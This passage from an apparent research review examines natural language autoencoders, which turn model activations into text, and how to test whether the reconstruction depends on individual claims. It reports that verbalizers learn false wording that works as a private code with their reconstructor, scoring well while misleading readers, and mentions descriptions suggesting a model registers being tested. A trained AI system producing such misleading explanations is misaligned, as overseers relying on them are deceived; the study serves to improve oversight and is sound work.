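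The layer a claim is based on also matters. Bazzani and Mossing built a version whose verbalizer reads activations from 28 layers, but its reconstructor rebuilds only the activation at layer 24. A claim based on another layer could be accurate and still not affect the score.

### Ways to change a claim

Deleting a claim is only one way to test it. The table shows five edits to J2, "The text mentions the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty."

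| Edit | Result | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The sentence disappears | Does the reconstruction need this claim? | Other claims may repeat it |
| Masking | "The text mentions ___." | Does it need these words? | The filler may be unfamiliar |
| Flip | "The text mentions the Annals of the Ming Dynasty." | Does it need this entity and not another? | The new entity adds false information |
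| Category | "The text mentions a court chronicle." | Does it need the specific entity or only its type? | The category may give the entity away |
| Paraphrase | "The text refers to the official chronicle of the Joseon kings." | How much does rewording alone matter? | The meaning may shift slightly |

The comparison between edits is more informative than any one of them. Suppose the original description scores 0.70, and the edited versions score as follows:

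| Edit to J2 | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Category | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Flip | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the claim that the text mentions a court chronicle, but which chronicle hardly matters. The flip lowers the score by 0.08 more than deletion does, probably because "Ming" points the reconstructor toward Chinese history. Li and Janson's distinction between deleting information and spoofing a model applies here, since the flip gives the reconstructor false information.

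Flipping a claim can also affect the score less than deleting it. If the reconstructor treats all East Asian dynasties alike, changing "Joseon" to "Ming" will barely affect the score, but deleting the claim may still lower it. A flip therefore tests whether a particular detail matters, while deletion tests the whole claim, including its theme.

Flips rarely turn a claim into its exact opposite. Denamganaï gives the example of changing "trademark" to "copyright", which isn't the same as "not trademark" because a conversation could be about neither. If the original claim is false, a flip may replace it with another false claim, as changing "Kristopher Ellis" to "Martin Cole" in the description of Jonn Hart would. That change could show that the reconstructor's output depends on the name, but not that the name is correct.

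Masking is the edit that takes the least compute, because it needs no second model to write a replacement. Dingeto masked claims by replacing their words with a neutral filler. Given one claim that the flip test had marked as load-bearing and one that it hadn't, masking ranked the load-bearing one higher 99.7% of the time. This supports using masking as a quick substitute for flips on specific claims, but it doesn't show that the two would agree about themes.

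Replacing a detail with its category has an advantage over a flip because it removes information without inserting anything false. For example, "the text mentions the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty" entails "the text mentions a court chronicle", so the edited claim is true whenever the original is. To separate themes from the details that entail them, one could first replace the details with their categories and record the drop, then delete the theme and record the further drop.

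Paraphrasing a description shows how much of a drop in its score could come from wording alone. Dingeto's descriptions scored 0.84 on average, and paraphrasing them in full lowered this to 0.75. That loss of 0.09 is larger than two of the three thresholds for a single claim, so a claim could appear load-bearing only because the editor reworded the rest of the description. Denamganaï measured the loss from paraphrasing as a share of the loss from substituting a description of another conversation, and found it was only 2.1%. On the same scale, Dingeto's loss was about 11%. The two studies used different texts and different paraphrasing models, so each test needs its own paraphrase control.

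### Checking the edits

Dingeto defines a valid edit as one that flips exactly one claim and changes nothing else. Dingeto compared two language models for writing these edits. One produced valid edits 68.4% of the time, and the other, Gemma-4-12B, did so 99.3% of the time. Most of the invalid edits were too large because the model also rewrote text around the claim. These oversized edits inflated the apparent dependence on claims about sevenfold, so a reconstruction that depended on 3% of claims might appear to depend on about 20%. Dingeto withdrew several results from an earlier version of the study after finding that oversized edits had affected about a third of its labels.

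Edits can also be too small to change the meaning. Denamganaï asked a language model to change a specified number of claims in a description while keeping its grammar, length and structure. At least 96% of the wording stayed the same, but a judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the edits meant to change one claim, 71% for two claims, and 75% for four. An edit that leaves the meaning intact would make almost any claim look unimportant, so the main results include only confirmed edits.

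In the easiest cases, the judge labeled 97.5% of identical pairs as having the same meaning and all heavily altered pairs as different. A confirmed edit has therefore almost certainly changed the meaning, but some rejected edits may have changed it too subtly for the judge to notice.

The format in *AtomEval* (2026), a method for comparing claims before and after rewriting, could make such checks more precise. It represents a claim as a subject, a relation, an object and modifiers such as negation, time, place and quantity. J3 would have the title of the Annals as its subject, "appears in" as its relation, the text as its object, and "twice" and "earlier" as modifiers. A valid flip of the number would change only "twice". The edit would be too large if it also changed the subject, and it would have failed if every part stayed the same.

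Even a valid flip changes words as well as meaning. As a control, Denamganaï replaced the same number of words without aiming to make a particular claim false. Words that the verbalizer considered plausible might be true of the conversation, so Denamganaï took replacements from descriptions of other conversations. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, be absent from the input, and differ enough in meaning not to be a synonym. Such a word has no basis in the conversation, but it doesn't necessarily make a claim false. If these replacements lower the score as much as flips do, the drop from flips gives no evidence that the reconstructor responds to the claim's truth.

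A threshold also has to exceed the score's ordinary variation. Dingeto estimated this variation from flips that carried no real signal and found that 95% of them moved the score by no more than 0.017. The lowest threshold, 0.02, is just above that. The same threshold could be too low for another NLA or editing method.

### A procedure for testing claims

Researchers have used the steps marked "established" on NLA descriptions or in fact checking. Those marked "inferred" follow from the problems described above but still need testing on NLAs.

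1. Save one description of the activation, and use the same reconstructor for every comparison. (Established)
2. Split the description with a fixed prompt and fixed examples, and record the number of claims. (Established)
3. Discard claims that the description doesn't make, and add any that the split missed. (Established in fact checking)
4. Group claims that repeat or entail one another. Test each group as a unit as well as testing its members. (Inferred)
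5. Rejoin the claims and compare the score with that of the original description. If it is much lower, edit the original instead of the list. (Inferred)
6. Label each claim as a theme, entity or detail, and as a claim about the input, upcoming text or the model's processing. Check claims about the input against the full text. (Established, except that published checks leave out upcoming text and processing)
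7. Delete each claim and calculate its necessity. For specific claims, also try a flip or a mask. (Established)
8. Replace specific claims with their categories to see whether the detail matters or only its type. (Inferred)
9. Reject edits that change more than one claim or leave the meaning intact. (Established)
10. Measure the effect of paraphrases and of replacing the same number of words at random, and set the threshold above the ordinary variation in the score. (Established)
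11. Calculate sufficiency by scoring each claim alone, and compare it with an empty text, a statement true of every activation, and an unrelated claim of the same length. (Inferred)
12. Report each result as dependence of the reconstruction, together with the splitting method, the type of edit and the baseline. (Inferred)

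## What happens when single claims are removed or changed?

The most direct way to test a claim in an NLA's description is to delete it and see how much worse the reconstruction gets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that were checkable against the original text, judge whether each was true, and judge whether the false ones were at least related to the text.

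On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, a description of a text about the Joseon dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. That false claim still points the reconstructor toward Korean history, whereas an invented remark about a white jacket would not.

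Both trends were noisy for individual texts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. Some of the noise probably comes from Haiku's labels, which were sometimes wrong. Overlap between claims may add more, because deleting a true claim has little effect if another claim repeats it.

If true claims were much more useful than false ones, further training should gradually replace the false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, but the share of false claims stayed roughly level during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of wrong or unsupported claims rose as the reconstructions improved. The average advantage of true claims was apparently too small to make the descriptions more accurate.

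### Flipping specific claims

An average effect doesn't show how many claims matter. Dingeto counted the claims that matter for a publicly released NLA that describes activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A language model picked out the specific claims that stood out in each description, and an editing model flipped them one at a time. Dingeto filtered out edits that changed more than the intended claim, leaving 1,517 claims. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

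The table shows how many claims were load-bearing for the reconstruction at each of the three thresholds. The last column follows from the percentages.

| Drop in score that counts | Share of claims | 95% interval | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% | 64 |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% | 32 |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% | 24 |

Most flips therefore had almost no effect, but more than a third of those that passed the lowest threshold also passed the highest.

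The score's ordinary variation, or noise floor, was 0.017, so the lowest threshold is only slightly above it. But among flips that carry no real signal, only about 2 in 10,000 changed the score by more than 0.02 in the wrong direction. If noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, noise would account for fewer than one of the 64 claims.

Dingeto treats the percentages as lower bounds because a control showed that the score can miss information in the activation. The control added candidate topics to descriptions and ranked the topics by the resulting score. The correct topic, which the activation certainly contained, came first only 28% of the time. If flips missed real dependence this often, the true shares would be about 15%, 8% and 6%. This estimate is rough because adding a topic to a finished description differs from changing a detail within it. Still, most of the specific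 claims would remain below the threshold.

One reason for the low shares may be that the activation doesn't contain most of the details. Dingeto trained simple decoders to recover information from single activations. After correction for chance, they recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time. If a detail is missing from the activation, responding to it can't normally improve the reconstruction, so the reconstructor has little opportunity to learn to use it. (The exception is false wording that the verbalizer and reconstructor both come to rely on.)

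Dingeto also tried to train the verbalizer to write claims that the reconstruction depends on. Two training methods rewarded it for clauses whose removal or alteration would affect the score. The rewards rose, but the share of load-bearing claims at the lowest threshold rose only from 4.2% to 4.6% with one method and stayed at 4.2% with the other. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. A score based on clauses can therefore improve even if no claim becomes more important.

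### How a text can matter when its claims don't

The results look very different when an edit affects the whole description. Dingeto tried five such edits:

| Edit to the whole description | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
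| Mask content words, such as nouns and verbs | 0.04 | 4% |

Changing a single claim usually made no measurable difference to the score, but masking all the content words left almost none of it. The gaps left by masking are unlikely to explain this drop, since masking function words also leaves gaps and preserved 85% of the score.

Both results can hold if many words share the same information. Suppose a description contains ten claims that all point toward the same theme, and each additional claim closes 40% of the remaining gap between the current score and 0.84. With *k* claims, the score is

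score = 0.84 × (1 − 0.6ᵏ)

Deleting any one of the ten claims lowers the score from 0.835 to 0.832, a drop of 0.003 that is far below Dingeto's lowest threshold. The drop is 0.018 when three claims are deleted and first passes the threshold when four are deleted, at 0.034. Deleting all ten would leave a score of zero. Each claim therefore has almost no necessity, even though any one alone would score 0.34, which is considerable sufficiency.

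Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains sufficient information. In this example, the whole description and many smaller parts of it are each sufficient, but no single claim is necessary.

Training gives some indirect evidence that the text that survives it usually contributes something. In one variation on the Qwen NLA, every warm-start summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it to every description. Once training began to reward accurate reconstructions, the sentence disappeared within 100 of about 780 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that is always the same can't help distinguish one activation from another. Text that varies with the activation may survive because it helps a little, even if no single claim passes a threshold.

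Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited whole descriptions to test whether the verbalizer encoded hidden information in its choice of words. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points each lowered the FVE only slightly. These losses did not grow during training, so the researchers found little evidence of a hidden code.

Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the description coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Both removed information, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count the loss as evidence of a code. Even contradictory claims can be informative, as with the three wrong versions of Jonn Hart's name. The result also fits the idea that many claims each contribute to the FVE, since each rewrite removed several claims at once.

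### Why small edits barely change the error

Geometry also helps explain why single edits have little effect. In Denamganaï's measurements of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using activations from chat conversations, the reconstruction missed the true activation by an average angle of 22°. Changing one token of the description moved the reconstruction by 1.6°, at almost a right angle to the existing error.

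Similarly, if you are 22 km west of a tower and walk 1.6 km north, your distance from it grows by only 0.06 km, to 22.06 km. Flipping one claim increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06°, compared with 23.86° for substituting a description of a different conversation.

Denamganaï estimates, from a curve fitted to larger edits, that changing about 62 tokens would move the reconstruction by 22°. On the map, walking 22 km north would leave you 31 km from the tower, 9 km farther than at the start. Sixty-two separate increases of 0.06 would add up to less than 4. So if large edits also move the reconstruction sideways, they increase the error by more than twice the sum of the single-token increases. Adding up the results for single claims would underestimate how much the whole description matters.

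Because of the geometry, a claim can also affect the reconstruction without noticeably changing its error. A test could instead measure how far the reconstruction moves, which would detect smaller effects. But movement doesn't show whether the edit made the reconstruction better or worse, and rewording can also cause a lot of movement. In Denamganaï's experiment, light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78° on average, about 30 times as much as a flip.

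The reconstructor responds weakly to meaning. The original description beat a version with one false claim in 60.2% of comparisons. It beat versions made by six kinds of single-word swap, which weren't meant to make a claim false, in only 48% to 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, that fluent false claims would be harder to detect than mechanical word swaps. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is only modest evidence.

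### The last paragraph or the first sentence?

Some parts of a description matter much more than others. The released NLA for Gemma-3-12B almost always produces three short paragraphs. The first identifies the kind of document, the second quotes surrounding text, and the third describes the last token and what could follow it. For an activation at the word "problematic", for instance, the third paragraph states that the word ends a clause and a noun must come next.

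Deleting the third paragraph increases the reconstruction error much more than deleting the first two together. An activation depends heavily on the token at which the model produced it, so a paragraph that names the token provides a lot of information. Consistent with this, the NLA reconstructs activations for whole words well but has more trouble with spaces and punctuation marks, which occur in many different contexts and so provide less information about the activation.

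The third paragraph might also matter because of its position. The reconstructor produces its output at the end of its prompt, just after the last paragraph, and might rely more on nearby text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that shuffling the bullet points barely lowered the FVE, which is some evidence against this. However, they tested Claude models, so the same test on Gemma would be more convincing.

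*NLA Thought Anchors* points to the other end of the description. It uses the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from the model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It applies Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method to descriptions: for each sentence, the verbalizer writes 40 new continuations. The paper then measures the reconstruction error and checks whether the new description still contains the answer to the problem.

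The first sentence was the most important for both outcomes. The pattern was less clear when the model had answered incorrectly. The post reports that importance was then more evenly spread across sentences, but also that the last sentence mattered most for whether the description contained the model's own answer. The reconstructions were about 30% worse for incorrect answers, and some descriptions degenerated into repetition or blocks of emoji, which makes it difficult to compare the meaning of their sentences.

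Deletion and resampling can give different results for the same reason as in tests of reasoning steps. Deletion leaves the later sentences unchanged, while resampling lets an early sentence affect the result through all the sentences that follow.

Suppose a description has two sentences and a score of 0.80. The first states that the text is a solution to a math problem. The second states that the last token introduces the final answer, 18. The two tests might give these results:

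| Sentence tested | Score after deletion | Score after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Deleting the first sentence has little effect, because the second contains the most useful information. Resampling makes the first sentence look important, because if the verbalizer begins with "This is a forum post" instead, it may go on to describe the post and never mention the answer.

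The second sentence has the opposite pattern. Deleting it removes the answer, but resampling usually brings the answer back, because the verbalizer still has the activation and may write nearly the same sentence again. Only resampled versions that differ in meaning count as changes, and there may be few among 40 samples. Macar and colleagues had the same problem with steps that reappeared later in a model's reasoning.

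The first sentence of a description can be load-bearing for what the verbalizer writes next, while the last paragraph is load-bearing for what the reconstructor can recover from the finished text. Deletion is better for finding which claims in an existing description support its reconstruction, while resampling is more useful for finding why the verbalizer produced that description.

The two results also come from different experiments. The Gemma test used random positions in ordinary documents and chats, while the Qwen test used positions at or near the answer to a math problem. One test removed whole paragraphs, and the other replaced single sentences. Differences between the models or texts could explain some of the disagreement, so a fair comparison would run both tests on the same descriptions.

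*NLA Thought Anchors* includes a test closer to deleting a claim, which removes every mention of the final answer from a description. At the marker just before the answer, the removal increased reconstruction error more when the model went on to answer correctly than when it answered incorrectly. At the answer itself, the increase was about the same in both cases. The same claim can therefore matter more at one token than at the next, so a result for one position may not apply to the whole text.

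### Edited descriptions are unfamiliar too

A description with a paragraph missing is an out-of-distribution input for the reconstructor, which was trained on complete descriptions in a fixed format. Part of the damage from deleting the last paragraph may come from the unusual ending, since the training descriptions almost always ended with a remark about the last token.

Dingeto's results show that the form of the text can greatly affect the reconstructor's score. The reconstructor scored 0.84 when given a description, but only 0.27 when given the original text and 0.24 when given a paraphrase of it. Dingeto attributes only part of this gap to the reconstructor's specialization in descriptions, and takes the rest as evidence that descriptions do more than repeat the input. But the model computed the activation from the original text, so that text contains all the information needed to reproduce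 it, and the low score must come from how the reconstructor handles the text.

Shuffling the words of a description also shows this sensitivity, because it removes 63% of the score while keeping every word. Some of that loss reflects a real change in meaning, since word order matters. Denamganaï also found that shuffling did more damage than paraphrasing, though the effect was much smaller and measured on a different scale. Shuffling moved the reconstruction 15.2% of the way to the one produced from another conversation's description, compared with 2.1% for a typical paraphrase.

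Even a paraphrase can change the reconstruction. In Denamganaï's experiment, 5% of paraphrases moved it more than a quarter of the way to the reconstruction from another conversation's description, and reading the paraphrases did not reveal which ones would do this. A single paraphrase is therefore a weak control for a single claim, and it would be safer to use several and look at the spread of scores.

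Replacing a paragraph instead of deleting it preserves the format. With the Gemma NLA, however, substituting paragraphs from a randomly chosen description was consistently worse than deleting the originals. The replacement resembles the reconstructor's usual input but describes the wrong activation. In Li and Janson's terms, it both removes information and spoofs the reconstructor. This result shows that false content can do more damage than missing content, but it doesn't rule out format effects from deletion.

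Li and Janson's optimal constant suggests a better replacement. Researchers could search for the one paragraph, written in the usual style, that gives the lowest average error when it replaces the third paragraph of every description. It would probably be a vague remark that suits almost any token. Comparing the error it gives with the error from deletion would give some idea of how much damage the missing format causes.

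### Training on the last paragraph alone

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train a new NLA on the shortened text. A version for Qwen2.5-7B used only the last paragraph of each summary in its warm start. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps of the final training stage, compared with 0.70 after about 780 steps for an ordinary NLA trained on the same collection of documents.

This is a sufficiency test with retraining, similar to the version of ROAR that keeps only the top-ranked pixels. It suggests that descriptions written like a last paragraph can support reconstruction nearly as well as full ones, and that unfamiliar formatting alone doesn't explain the deletion result.

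But the new verbalizer doesn't have to write the same last paragraphs as the old one. Training rewards it for including whatever helps the reconstructor, so it may move the document's topic into the remaining paragraph. The result shows how much information this kind of description can carry, while the deletion test concerns the information in existing descriptions.

There is also no comparable result for the other paragraphs. If an NLA trained only on the first two also reached 0.67, they would be as sufficient as the last one. They might do well for the same reason, since the new verbalizer could learn to mention the last token in them. The gap of 0.03 could also come from the shorter training or from chance, since there was only one run of each kind, on one small model.

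A cleaner test would keep the original verbalizer and train only two new reconstructors, one on the last paragraphs of its descriptions and one on the first two paragraphs. The descriptions would stay the same, so any difference in FVE would reflect what each part contains and how well a reconstructor can learn to use it.

Training a separate reconstructor for every claim would be impractical. An alternative, based on Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masked fine-tuning, is to train one reconstructor on descriptions with random numbers of claims missing. This would prepare it for shortened descriptions, but like other retrained models, it might rely on different claims than the original reconstructor.

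## Must a claim that the reconstruction needs be true?

In its plain-language account of NLAs, Anthropic considers an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". This criterion doesn't require the explanation to be true. A claim can be true or false, and the reconstruction may or may not depend on it, so there are four possible cases.

Dingeto sorted claims into these cases in an artificial setting where the truth is always known. Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 stories that followed one template, each with a random name, place, object, activity and final discovery. Dingeto recorded an activation after the model had read the name, place and object, but before it read the activity and the discovery. The activation can't contain those last two details, because the model hadn't read them and couldn't predict them.

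In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. In the NLA's description, she is at a market with a mirror, then paints and finds a shell. The description still scored 0.94, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto flipped each detail and counted it as load-bearing for the reconstruction if the score fell by more than 0.05.

| Detail in the description | True? | Drop when flipped | Needed? |
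|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| Market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| Paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| Shell | No | 0.00 | No |

The reconstruction needed three of the false details and hardly needed the only true one. The detail that mattered most, "paint", refers to an event the model hadn't read about.

False words can help the reconstruction if they work as a code. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "market" when the story takes place in a forest, and the reconstructor has learned that "market" means forest. The reconstruction will be good, but the description will mislead anyone who reads it. "Paint" could similarly stand for something the activation does contain, perhaps part of the name, which might be why changing "Mia" made so little difference.

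### A reconstructor that never learned the code

Such codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs, three of which used the stories and two of which used a second set of texts about a marketplace. For the kinds of detail involved, the share of claims that the reconstruction needed was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto tested whether the codes were private to each verbalizer and its reconstructor by giving the same descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction needed fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new reconstructor still depended on the true claims that the original one had needed, so general weakness alone doesn't explain the drop. Another reconstructor, trained on sentences with different phrasing and a different order of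 details, gave nearly the same results.

It is less clear whether NLAs for full-size models use codes like these. Paraphrasing barely harmed reconstruction in the experiments of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues or in those of Denamganaï, who had expected to find a private code. But Denamganaï found that, for the same amount of rewording, words chosen by an outside model did slightly more damage than words chosen by the verbalizer. The difference was 0.073 (standard error 0.034), on a scale where 1 is the damage from using another conversation's description.

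A paraphrase keeps false claims. If someone rewrites Mia's description so that she holds a looking glass in a marketplace, both false details are still there. Paraphrasing can therefore reveal a code that depends on the choice between synonyms, but probably not one that depends on which false claim the verbalizer makes. An independently trained reconstructor would be a better test of a full-size NLA.

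False details can also help without being a code. In an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of the specific claims had no support in the text. Even so, swapping all the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. This is consistent with the finding that flipping one specific claim rarely matters, because the swap changed every specific detail at once. A wrong name can still be a useful clue. If a text mentions Mike and the description mentions James, the description still correctly indicates that the text contains an English man's name.

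### Starting from false descriptions

An NLA can learn to reconstruct activations well even if its training starts with falsehoods. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm start. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude's summary placed the craft's origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the resulting NLA with one that had an ordinary warm start.

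| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Training for reconstruction nearly closed the gap in FVE but left almost all the claims false. The NLA with the ordinary warm start also lost nearly two thirds of its true claims.

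The false summaries contained some accurate information. Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the last token matters most for reconstruction. The summary of the arpillera text, for example, correctly gave "wheat" as the last word. The judge scored only one or two claims per sentence, so a correct last word in an otherwise false sentence probably earned little credit. The falsehoods may also have followed patterns that the reconstructor could learn, since even a false history of a craft shows that the text is about a craft.

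The experiment therefore shows that FVE can be high even when a description contains very few true claims, but not that its content is irrelevant. It also used only one small model, with one run for each kind of summary.

### Why published truth rates are hard to compare

The share of false claims stayed roughly level as the Claude NLAs trained, but rose in Lek and colleagues' NLAs for three open models. To track the rise, they combined this share with the number of writing defects into one index. Over training, the correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

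These correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims. Both quantities rose during training, and two things that rise together will correlate even if neither causes the other. The descriptions also became more informative over the same period, as measured by how well they helped another model answer questions that distinguish a text from a very similar one.

The published truth rates come from different models, kinds of claim and ways of judging:

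| Model described | Claims counted | Judge | Share true or supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Themes | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Named entities | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Details | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Claims about the input | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, released NLA | Claims about the input | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7% |
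| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained NLA | All claims the judge could check | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Names, numbers and similar details | Exact match with the text | 12% |

The two figures for Qwen2.5-7B nearly agree, but this may be a coincidence, because the judges scored claims differently. DeepSeek counted a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, while Claude Opus 4.8 skipped claims it couldn't decide and gave partial credit for others. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 looks more than twice as truthful on themes as on details, so the kind of claim matters a lot. The table can't show whether NLAs for larger models are more truthful, because the judges and claims also differ between models.

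### What the reconstruction score can't reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction score itself. Since the activation *H* and the reconstructor's guess *u* both have length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2(*u* · *H*), where *u* · *H* is the cosine of the angle between them. A description usually fits many possible activations, so the best guess is the one with the lowest average error over all of them. If *μ* is the mean of those activations, the average error is

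2 − 2(*u* · *μ*)

This is lowest when *u* points in the same direction as *μ*, where it equals 2 − 2‖*μ*‖. The result depends only on the mean of the possible activations, so a description got no reward for calling an activation horizontal in the earlier example with four directions. Training does not reward keeping true information of this kind, but it does reward false wording that brings the guess closer to the activation.

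Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, gives the reconstructor a different task. It receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

*x* = *a* × activation + *b* × random noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

and has to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, and the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise between the two. A description that calls the activation horizontal rules out "up", so the estimate moves to the right and the error falls.

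The verbalizer gets a higher reward when there is less total error across noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. In the example with four directions, calling the activation horizontal gives a reward about 0.69 higher than an uninformative description does. This difference is the natural logarithm of 2, the expected gain from information that halves the possibilities.

The table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary method. Accuracy is the share of questions about the text, such as its topic or language, that another model answered correctly from the description alone.

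| Model described | Wrong or unsupported claims, ordinary | Wrong or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the ordinary method's and contained fewer false claims and 36% to 50% fewer writing defects. When the other model had to predict whether the described model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did better than the ordinary method for Gemma and worse for the other two.

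Most of the claims were still wrong or unsupported, and neither the new reward nor the old one checks whether claims are true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the setups may explain some of the improvement. It is also unclear why rewarding more kinds of information should reduce false claims.

### Identifying an activation without knowing what is true of it

Denamganaï attributes the problem to a mismatch between training and use. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild one activation from one description, not to choose between two descriptions of the same activation. But someone who uses an NLA to oversee a model needs to know which of several competing claims is true.

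Denamganaï's comparisons between descriptions of activations from 40 chat conversations measure this gap. In each comparison, the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation won. The original descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with versions in which one claim had been made false.

The second figure comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes chance. Changing two or four claims gave similar results.

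The false claims in the altered descriptions barely affected the reconstructor's ability to identify the right activation. When it had to match a description to one of the 40 activations, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% with the altered ones.

The test favors the NLA because it compares the reconstructor's guesses with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But it may also be unfair to the NLA, because Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true. Lek and colleagues' judge found support for only 7% of this NLA's claims on a different set of texts. If the conversation descriptions were similarly inaccurate, many edits replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason to expect the original to do better. A test limited to claims already checked against the conversation would show how much of the weak result comes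 from inaccurate descriptions.

Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for descriptions that support true claims over similar false ones. Such training would need claims whose truth is known, and these are easiest to get when the claims are about the input.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a description explains anything. Reconstruction only requires a phrase to identify a state, which means distinguishing it from other states. A phrase can do this without characterizing the state, which means describing what the state does.

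For the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first phrase suggests how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would give both phrases the same score. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is an idealization, because a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would lead to somewhat different reconstructions.

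They interpret the deletion results for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way. False claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, though all false claims should matter equally little if the reconstructor responded to truth. The pattern makes more sense if claims help by pointing toward the right region of activation space, and true claims help most because they usually point closest to it. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

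An obvious objection is that words about a model's plans can affect the reconstruction, as they did when the couplet's rabbit became a mouse. Šekrst and Geld reply that the effect of such words on the score depends only on where they move the reconstruction, not on whether they are true.

Their argument shows that a good score isn't evidence for a claim about a state's role, though it doesn't show that such claims are usually false. They recommend that NLAs report identifying claims separately from characterizing claims, and label the latter as hypotheses until an experiment on the model supports them. This would help readers, but a good score doesn't guarantee that identifying claims are true either. For example, "market" was false, yet it helped to identify the activation from Mia's story.

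### Trusting themes and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and checking important conclusions by other methods. They tested the advice about recurrence by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens.

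Some of this effect may come from the kind of claim, since a text's theme usually stays the same from one token to the next while details change. Recurrence also can't rule out a code, because a verbalizer that writes "market" for every forest may do so at every token.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best for claims about ordinary behavior, where people need it least because they can check those claims by other means. Researchers may have no independent evidence about a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, however, that descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that some internal state differs between the two, and that the state could represent artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested.

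### Rewarding true claims

Choosing the most accurate of several descriptions reduces false claims only a little. When Dingeto had a judge choose from five descriptions of the same activation, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. Accurate descriptions were too rare for the judge to find many.

Bazzani and Mossing instead changed the verbalizer's reward. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they trained for another 50 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. The judge read the text up to the activation, along with four possible continuations, and gave each description an accuracy score *s* from 1 to 9. The new reward was

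reward = reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (*s* − 5) ÷ 4

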